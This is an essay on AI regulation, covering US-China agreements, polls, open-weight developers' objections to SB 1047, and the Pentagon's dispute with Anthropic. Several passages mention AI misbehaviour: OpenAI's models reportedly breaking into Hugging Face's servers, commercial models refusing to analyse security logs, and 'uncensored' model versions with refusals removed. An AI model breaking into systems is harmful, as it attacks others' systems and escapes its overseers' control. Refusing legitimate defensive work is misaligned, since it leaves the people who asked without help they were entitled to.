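The obvious answer to the fear of unilateral restraint is a rule that both sides accept. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed superintelligence and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

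These agreements show that China will discuss limits, but they are a long way from a joint rule on models, since a channel for incidents does not oblige any developer to test anything. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought AI posed a shared risk but expected competition to get in the way of cooperation, and the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. A stricter agreement would need some way to catch cheating. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which is hard to hide, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell what the computers inside are doing.

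### How much Americans care about leading

The public cares less about the AI race than its leaders do. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too or not at all important. Only 22% chose "extremely important", according to Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026).

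| Group | Extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 22% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 54% | 14% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 34% | 29% |
| Aged 18–29 | 26% | 36% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 11% |
| Men | 50% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 25% |

Many Americans also reject the premise that their country is ahead. When Pew asked whether China or the United States was more advanced in developing AI, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said they were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Even among Republicans, 30% named China and 17% the United States. A warning that regulation will squander the American lead may not persuade people who do not think there is one. They could instead conclude that the country must hurry to catch up, but Pew did not ask about that.

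Pew also did not ask whether leading in AI mattered more than regulating it, so the 43% are not necessarily opponents of regulation. Many people want both. Older Americans were the most eager to lead, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, people over 65 were also more convinced than younger people that AI requires regulation. In the October survey by Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 68% of Republicans said there was too little regulation of AI. If that figure and Pew's 54% are both about right, at least 22% of Republicans think it very important to lead in AI and also want more rules. When Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between safety and innovation, Americans leaned towards safety.

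## Why many open-source developers object to rules on models

Developers who publish the weights of their models object to some requirements because they cannot meet them, though a company like OpenAI could without much trouble. This objection has little to do with cost or China.

When someone uses a closed model, each request goes to servers that the developer or its partners control. The developer can log the request, refuse it, suspend the account, correct a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is a file that people can download, run on their own computers without an internet connection, and alter by fine-tuning. The developer may never learn who they are. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes such releases as irreversible.

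A law can rule out open release without mentioning it. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), who work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, call such laws "bans in disguise". Their clearest example is a duty to revoke a licence. Nobody can revoke an open-source licence, so a developer under that duty could not use one. Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act created a subtler problem by covering any model operating even partly in New York State. Someone who publishes weights in Texas cannot control whether a New Yorker runs them.

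The objection is strong against duties that continue after release but much weaker against duties that come before it. A developer can test a model and record the results before publishing the weights, just as the maker of a closed model can. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models relies on this difference. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the code takes into account that open-weight models are hard to monitor and steers their developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the models. Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, has reportedly committed to the code.

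### The disputed clauses of SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, included both kinds of duty. Legislators rewrote it several times in 2024, so some of the best-known complaints were about wording removed before the bill passed.

#### Shutdown

An early draft of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down a model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the possession of "a person". Read literally, that included a stranger's laptop. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi quoted an amendment that replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. He thought this had been the original intention.

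In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed narrowing the shutdown duty again, to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. A developer could build the shutdown into the hardware that ran the model rather than the model itself. The committee wrote in its analysis that the open-source community could "rest easy" about kill switches in downloaded models. Its draft still listed "a covered model" without qualification, but the version that passed added the words "controlled by a developer". The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty did not cover copies on other people's computers.

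The fear of a kill switch thus had some basis in the bill's first wording but almost none in its last. The fear persisted, and in September a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still cited kill switches when it asked Governor Newsom for a veto. The final bill did require operators of very large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer who was using enough computing power to train a covered model, but an amateur renting a few chips would not have come near that amount.

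#### Liability for altered versions

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, Midha (2024) warned that the bill would make developers legally liable for how others used or modified their models. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that developers could not guarantee that nobody would misuse their models to cause enormous damage.

The Assembly committee shared part of this worry. Under its June draft, responsibility for a fine-tuned model passed to whoever had altered it only if they had used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a new model subject to the bill. The analysis compared this with leaked figures for GPT-4, which suggested training on about 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI had said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples,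 or roughly 200,000 tokens. As a share of the original training, that is

200,000 / 13 trillion ≈ 0.0000015%

If computing power rises in proportion to the number of tokens, the original developer would have been responsible for modifications up to about 20 million times larger than the smallest one that matters. According to the analysis, it was doubtful that anyone could guarantee a model's safety across that range.

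Senator Wiener's August amendments addressed much of this. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists them. Developers had to take reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. They were responsible only for harm that their model had caused or "materially enabled", so they would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The state could seek civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties, which exempted practically every hobbyist, academic and small company building on someone else's model.

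For the few companies able to publish a model large enough to be covered, a real problem remained. In the text that the California Legislature passed, three duties extended to derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them:

- to take reasonable care that safeguards prevented critical harm
- to take reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a model's actions back to it
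- not to release a model if it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm

Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, likened the tracing duty to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The duty applied only "as far as reasonably possible", which would have protected a developer who could do very little. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted liability for a violation onto users, and open-source licences almost always disclaim liability.

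The ban on unreasonably risky releases mattered most. Suppose a model knows how to make a biological weapon and the only protection is its training to refuse. A company that keeps the weights private can rely on the refusals to some extent and add filters and monitoring, but one that publishes the weights has to assume that somebody will remove the refusals. The ban might therefore have allowed the closed release and prevented the open one. Supporters of the bill would say this is the right result because the open release is more dangerous.

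No existing model was large enough for SB 1047 to cover in mid-2024, but Dean Ball, a sceptic of the bill, was thinking about future models. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he called the final version "a kind of purgatory for open models". Companies could still publish weights, but they could not know how capable a model had to be before a court would find the risk unreasonable.

#### Certification

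Midha also wrote that developers would have to certify a model's safety before they began training it. The bill then in print required such an assessment, but only from developers who wanted an exemption from its other duties. The Chamber of Commerce correctly pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but it was wrong to claim that this would stop companies from training frontier models, since a developer could have trained one without claiming the exemption. The committee proposed deleting the exemption the day before Midha's piece appeared.

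Opponents also complained that the bill would send developers to prison. Wiener called this "absolutely false" in an interview with Lawfare and blamed some people at Andreessen Horowitz for spreading it. The claim was misleading, but it was based on earlier drafts that required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty and replaced the certificate with a statement of compliance to the attorney general, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

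Critics might have put more emphasis on how long that duty lasted. Developers had to file the statement every year for as long as the model remained in use or available to the public. A company can stop filing by retiring a closed model, but it cannot retire an open one that thousands of strangers have copied, and so might have had to keep filing indefinitely.

### What developers say open weights are good for

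These objections matter more if open-weight models are more than a convenience for hobbyists. In July 2026 a group of companies including Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, and Andreessen Horowitz argued in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that they are much more than that. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, among them Nvidia, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI. Many of them profit from open models by selling chips, hosting or services built on top, which is a reason to check their claims but not to reject them.

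The signatories argue that open models are easier for outsiders to examine, while closed ones can fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. The precedent is open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report a flaw. A model's weights are much harder to read than code, so the comparison is imperfect, but researchers who have them can still study the model's internal workings and attack its safeguards more thoroughly than they could through a company's website.

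Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have lowered average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $25 billion. That estimate depends on open models doing the same work equally well. The savings also depend on the user. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. One member had processed 8 billion tokens for $20 of electricity, which would have cost $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models.

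An older objection is that rules could concentrate power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that safety rules could leave the most powerful technology to groups rich enough to train it or ruthless enough to steal it. Open weights let more people use and adapt a model, and they let customers leave a supplier. They do much less to help people create a model, because training a frontier model still takes a data centre. A small developer who relies on free models from Meta or Alibaba still depends on those companies to keep publishing them.

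Defenders sometimes need open models, as Hugging Face found after OpenAI's models broke into its servers in July 2026. Its staff asked commercial American models to analyse the logs, but the models refused because the logs contained working attack code, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events without the exposed passwords leaving its own computers. A closed developer could solve part of this problem by giving approved security teams a version with fewer refusals, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

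In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that a free model running locally might protect billions of devices that a $200-a-month subscription cannot. Dario Amodei, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, doubts that free models would offer similar protection in biology, because a defence against a weaponised virus would take years.

### The dispute over Chinese models

The industry letter was a response to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026 and that came close to the best American models. Within a week the White House said that Moonshot had built it partly by distillation, that is, by training it on the outputs of another model, Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that officials could cite security to press American companies to avoid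 Chinese models, without needing an outright ban.

A ban would affect many developers. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, according to its chief executive, Clément Delangue. Ramaswamy and Perault say that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese models. The figures measure different things, and both come from companies with an interest in the subject, but both indicate that many American products now use Chinese weights.

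Critics accused Anthropic, which had not signed the letter, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists or foreign armies, since the ban would be unlikely to apply to them. Anthropic and the signatories therefore agreed on the narrow question of a ban.

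Amodei and the signatories disagree about testing. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones from startups and universities. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are released, but they prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. Waiting for demonstrated harm is a reasonable policy for products that their makers can withdraw, but it is riskier for released weights because nobody can withdraw them.

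Amodei acknowledges that his proposal has a weakness too. The tests would be effective only if they were global and China took part. An American rule that kept a dangerous American model off the internet would achieve little if an equally dangerous Chinese one appeared a month later.

### Whether rules on uses would be enough

The usual reply to the developers is that any safeguard they build into an open model can be removed. Removing safeguards is common practice on r/LocalLLaMA, where "uncensored" versions of models are popular. Members use them for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things, and complain that the filters on commercial models are paternalistic. Most of these uses are harmless, but the same techniques also remove refusals that protect other people. On 30 July 2026, the congressional Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter questioning Delangue about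 tools on Hugging Face for making sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Researchers are looking for safeguards that are harder to remove. Amodei mentions work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular" training as one promising method.

Developers generally answer that the law should punish harmful uses and not regulate models. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, made an early version of this argument in a remark reproduced by Willison (2023), saying that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C programming language, even though someone might write malware in it. Delangue compares model weights to steel, online access to engines, and finished applications to cars. He argues that governments crash-test cars, but nobody asks a steel mill to guarantee what people will build. He would apply employment law to an AI hiring tool whether it ran on an open model or a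 spreadsheet. He would also place duties on companies that sell online access, since they have customers and can watch for abuse.

This division is sensible for most products. But someone who downloads weights to plan an attack can skip the two layers that Delangue wants to regulate, leaving no application to inspect and no company watching the requests. Jeremie Harris, who has advised governments on AI security, objected more broadly in testimony to Canada's parliament, available on openparliament.ca. He said that some risks come from the model itself, and that regulating its endless applications one at a time is a losing game of "whac-a-mole".

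The comparison with steel also leaves out materials that governments control at the source. The European Union restricts sales of concentrated ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, to the public because it can be used to make bombs. Whether a model's weights should be treated like steel or like ammonium nitrate depends on what the model can do, which can only be found out by testing it.

Lee and colleagues report that many members of r/LocalLLaMA object to rules on models because they think bad actors will exist whatever the law does. These members also expect a ban to push downloads from trusted sites to anonymous file-sharing, where files may be infected. That would be a real drawback. But the fact that some bad actors will remain isn't enough to reject a rule, which can still be worthwhile if it reduces the number of people able to do serious damage.

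Some open-source developers accept more regulation than this. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing software Drupal, proposes that model developers have duties over testing and release, distributors over the origin and integrity of files, product builders over permissions, and users over deliberate misuse. He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would.

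His first condition is close to what policy researchers call marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. This is a fair standard, but when many companies publish models, each release may add so little danger to the one before that none fails the test, even as the total danger keeps growing.

### How representative the vocal developers were

Developers' objections dominated the technical debate over SB 1047, but most people in the technology industry may not have shared them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported that 64% of voters who worked in technology supported the bill in July 2024 and 17% opposed it.

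| July 2024 poll | All voters | Technology workers |
|---|---|---|
| Support SB 1047 | 59% | 64% |
| Oppose SB 1047 | 20% | 17% |
| Require tests for catastrophic abilities | 73% | 70% |
| Make developers liable for catastrophic harm | 70% | 60% |
| Newsom should sign the bill | 52% | 64% |

This is the July poll whose wording favoured the bill, and the institute's release does not give the number of technology workers among the 1,000 respondents. If there were 100, their margin of error would be about 16 points, compared with 5.2 for the full sample. That is too small to turn a 47-point lead into a deficit, but it makes the differences between the two columns unreliable. In one of the larger differences, technology workers were 10 points less likely than voters as a whole to support liability, a common complaint among open-source developers.

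"Working in technology" is also a broad category that includes salespeople and accountants, and very few people in it have ever published a model. People closer to the subject were not united against the bill either. *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reports that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed it in September 2024. They chose to sign, so, like the bill's critics, they are not a representative sample of their colleagues.

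Surveys of AI specialists are also evidence against the idea that expertise leads people to oppose regulation. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that American AI experts were far more enthusiastic about AI than the public but shared the public's worry that regulation would not go far enough. A survey of about 250 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found more hesitation, but it asked about AI that might have experiences of its own, not about frontier safety. On a scale from −2 to 2, the researchers' average support was −0.09 for regulating such systems now, −1.17 for never regulating them, and 0.79 for developers adopting safeguards themselves, the option they favoured most.

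None of these surveys singled out people who build on open-weight models. The closest evidence is the study of r/LocalLLaMA. Lee and colleagues collected more than 50,000 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 and closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments. The comments on regulation were largely hostile. Members thought the "kill switch" was incompatible with open release, suspected that talk of safety was a cover for large companies' interests, and thought the risk of misuse was low. Some also thought companies released models openly to make later laws pointless to enforce.

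The study examines how members think and does not measure how common each view is. It draws on the most-discussed threads on each topic, which tend to attract people with strong opinions, and half of the participants in the sample had written only one comment. Opposition to regulation was also a small part of what members talked about. They valued open models mostly because the models let them keep patients' records private, avoid sudden changes to an online service and experiment without paying for each request. Hardly any of them would have had duties under SB 1047, but they stood to lose the free models supplied by companies that would have.

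## Why people distrust the regulators

Most Americans share the doubts about regulators held by members of r/LocalLLaMA who suspect that safety rules serve large companies, though those members are unusual in opposing the rules themselves. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults in which 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Those shares add up to 126%, so at least 26% doubted both, and the true overlap is probably much larger.

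### Distrust of government and distrust of whoever governs

Pew had asked the same questions in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The table shows the share of each group with little or no confidence.

| Group | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 70% | 61% | 60% | 53% |
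| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 54% | 74% | 59% | 65% |

The parties changed places when the presidency changed hands. Doubt about the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. Suppose that doubt grew equally in both parties, and that the change of president then moved them equally far in opposite directions. The two effects would be

general growth in doubt: (20 − 9) / 2 = 5.5 points

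effect of the change of president: (20 + 9) / 2 = 14.5 points

Party therefore explains most of the change between the two surveys, but much less of the overall distrust. Even when their own party held the White House, 54% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. Most of the distrust seems to be of government itself, whichever party runs it, though distrust is about 15 points higher among people whose party is out of power.

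In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) describe an earlier Pew survey, from March 2025, in which 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 54% trusted the European Union. The EU has much stricter rules, so Democrats' distrust is not a general dislike of regulation. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and about a third trusted the EU. Only 47% of all respondents distrusted the United States in that survey, perhaps because the question named the country rather than its government.

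Pew did not ask people why they lacked confidence. In arguments over AI rules, critics of regulators mostly accuse them of incompetence, serving the industry, or using their powers for political ends.

### Incompetence

Regulators sometimes fail at their basic job. Between 1992 and 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission received six substantial complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff and investigated him more than once without discovering that he was running the largest Ponzi scheme in history. Criticizing regulators for such failures is narrower than the libertarian argument about knowledge, which would apply even to brilliant officials.

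AI makes the regulators' job harder. The standard federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, far below what a leading AI laboratory pays an experienced researcher. An agency that takes two years to write a testing standard may finish it after companies have replaced the models it was written for. Officials may also come to rely on the companies they regulate for expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

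Governments can hire capable specialists when they decide to. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to test frontier models. Regulators' incompetence is also a much stronger objection to some rules than to others. Under pre-release approval, an incompetent agency could delay safe models and approve dangerous ones, and its approval might reassure people who ought to be worried. A disclosure law requires less skill from officials, because journalists, researchers and rival companies can read what a developer publishes.

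### Capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, above all because the state can keep out competitors. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

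The theory rests on who has a reason to pay attention. Suppose a rule raises prices by $1 a year for each of 100 million customers and five companies share the gain. Each company receives

$100 million / 5 = $20 million a year

and can sensibly spend millions on lobbying to keep the rule. No customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $1. Politicians therefore hear mostly from the companies, even if nobody takes a bribe.

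Critics of AI regulation say the large laboratories are using it to limit competition. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A licence would be a real barrier to a newcomer, and the established laboratories would have the staff to obtain one and the contacts to influence its terms.

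The laboratories' behaviour only partly fits the accusation that they want regulation to shut out rivals. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is odd if it expected the bill to do that. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but that law spares startups and places its heaviest duties on Anthropic and a few other large developers. Companies can also profit from capturing a regulator and weakening it, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Many AI companies would benefit from a federal law that overrode the states' rules and replaced them with very little. Stigler's theory is therefore a reason to ask who gains from any proposal, including one to deregulate.

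A rule may be good even if a company gains from it. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. The bootleggers' profits were a drawback of the policy, but they did not prove the Baptists wrong about drink. For AI models, the danger of regulatory capture is greatest where officials have discretion over who may enter the market, as with licences, and smallest where a statute sets the threshold and the duties in advance.

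### Political misuse and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even a competent regulator that no company has captured can do harm if politicians use its powers against their critics. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a well-documented example of what people fear, although two courts disagree about whether the Pentagon broke the law.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

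On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

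#### The two sides' accounts

The government's main argument was that elected leaders and the officials they appoint must decide how the country fights. In a memorandum, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and complained that the company had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. This is a reasonable concern, since a commander has to know beforehand whether a tool will work.

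Anthropic replied that it was not trying to run the military. Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In court, the company argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

#### The rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.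 Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose sweeping penalties on a critic.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the decision. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon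 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

#### What the dispute implies for rules on models

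The Pentagon was acting as a customer, so the case is only indirect evidence of how an AI regulator would behave. But it suggests how much pressure officials could apply if they had more power. Anthropic lost its military business because of the supply chain label, whereas an official who could refuse to approve a model before its release could keep it from every customer in the country.

Legal safeguards helped, but slowly. The law at issue in California required Hegseth to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He did so, but Lin found nothing in the record about which measures the Pentagon had considered. Her final ruling came six months after the ban. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department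 of War*. Anthropic had warned that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A startup in the same position might have gone bankrupt before any judge ruled.

People's opinions about AI regulation did not determine whether they sided with Anthropic or the Pentagon. The libertarian Cato Institute supported Anthropic in court, as did Dean Ball, the sceptic who helped word a poll on SB 1047. Joel Thayer, who favours targeted rules on AI companies, supported the Pentagon.

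The dispute is a good argument for giving any AI regulator narrow powers, written criteria and deadlines, but a weaker one for having no AI law. The Pentagon used procurement laws that Congress had passed for other purposes, so blocking every AI bill would not have protected Anthropic.

### Whether distrust turns into opposition

If distrust of the government usually made people oppose regulation, there would be far more opponents than there are. The Annenberg survey, which began on the same day as Pew's, found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Even if everyone in that 8% also lacked confidence in the government, they would make up only

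8 / 67 ≈ 12%

of the people who lacked it. If both surveys are about right, at least 32% of Americans doubted the government's ability and still wanted it to do more.

Many people who lack confidence in the government may expect it to regulate too little. In Pew's 2024 survey, about six in ten adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026).

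#### Why distrustful societies want more regulation

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found that countries where people are less trusting tend to regulate more. The pattern held for trust in other people, companies and political institutions, and for several kinds of regulation, including rules on products and labour.

One explanation begins with people deciding whether to behave honestly in business. Dishonest firms harm their neighbours, for example by polluting, so the community may vote to restrict who can start a firm. But the officials who enforce the restrictions come from the same community and may demand bribes. People who expect most others to be dishonest will accept corrupt officials as better than uncontrolled firms. Heavy, corrupt regulation then makes honesty less rewarding, which keeps trust low. A society can therefore settle into either high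 trust with light regulation or low trust with heavy regulation.

A simplified example shows why someone might want a regulator they know to be corrupt. Suppose each dishonest firm does $200 of harm to other people, and regulation costs $40 per firm in bribes and delays. If *d* is the share of firms that are dishonest and *e* is the share of the harm that the regulator prevents, regulation is worth having when

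200 × *d* × *e* > 40, or *d* × *e* > 0.2

If half of all firms are dishonest, a regulator that prevents more than 40% of the harm is worth its cost, bribes included. If only a tenth are dishonest, a regulator isn't worth its cost even if it prevents all the harm. People therefore want regulation more when they distrust companies and less when they doubt the regulator, but those who think officials are corrupt can still want it if they think it prevents enough harm.

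Aghion and colleagues also tested the theory on individuals' survey answers and on changes in belief after socialism ended. Their results fit the American public, which distrusts both companies and the government but still wants more rules. But the results are not direct evidence about AI, and a pattern across countries may not hold among the citizens of one country.

#### Trust in government and support for slowing AI

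*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to measure support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of advanced AI, such as AI smarter than humans. On scales from 1 to 7, average support was 4.79 for slowing development and 4.71 for bans, both somewhat above the midpoint of 4.

They then estimated how support varied with trust in government, holding constant people's background and their trust in AI companies and in AI itself. The table shows how much support changes when trust in government rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. The change in support is also given in standard deviations.

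| Measure of trust in government | Slowing AI | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions combined | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Three questions, also holding perceived risk constant | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One direct question about trust | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One direct question, also holding perceived risk constant | 0.08 | 0.08 |

People who trusted the government more were therefore somewhat more willing to restrict AI, but the effects are small. Support for slowing AI had a standard deviation of 1.56 points on the seven-point scale, so the largest figure in the table is equivalent to about 0.36 points, and the 0.09 for the direct question is equivalent to about 0.14 points.

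Without those adjustments, the relationship reversed. People who reported more trust in government when asked directly were less likely to support slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) or banning it (−0.20). They also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, and people who trusted those saw less need for restrictions. So distrustful people as a group wanted more restriction, as Aghion and colleagues would predict. Distrust of the government reduced support only when Bullock and colleagues compared people with equal trust in AI companies and AI.

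One of the two measures of trust combined three questions, two of which were about whether governments had the power to regulate AI. That is closer to competence than to honesty. The link between trust and support for regulation was more than twice as strong with this measure as with the other. Doubts about whether regulation can work may therefore reduce support more than doubts about officials' motives, as in the simplified example.

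Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and support for regulation, though their survey of more than 14,000 people should have detected even a fairly small one. The two studies asked about different things, and someone can agree that AI needs rules without trusting the government to ban a technology. Lundgren and Tallberg's measure of trust may also have missed what people thought of the government's power to regulate AI. Neither study can establish causation, but together they suggest that distrust has little effect on support for the principle of regulation and a modest effect on support for drastic measures.

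The perceived danger of AI mattered far more. In the study by Bullock and colleagues, a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk went with increases of 0.49 in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans.

### Whom people would trust

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants strict AI rules, has collected polls on who should oversee AI. The group had a reason to choose polls that favour regulation, but most of them come from established pollsters. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 72% of Americans said independent experts should conduct safety tests. In a Fox News poll that December, only one voter in ten thought the president should regulate AI. In an August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves and 56% supported a federal agency.

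People seem to want different institutions for different jobs. Verasight's respondents most often held the companies primarily responsible for AI safety. This is compatible with the Gallup result, since a person can hold a company responsible for its product and still want someone else to test it. Independent testing addresses some worries about political misuse, but private testers have a conflict of interest if the companies they test choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their products, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed.

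Poll results differ most on whether people prefer the states or the federal government to regulate AI. In May 2025, Echelon Insights found that 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI appropriately. According to Public Citizen, voters preferred the states by more than three to one. But Annenberg's respondents preferred federal to state leadership by 52% to 15%.

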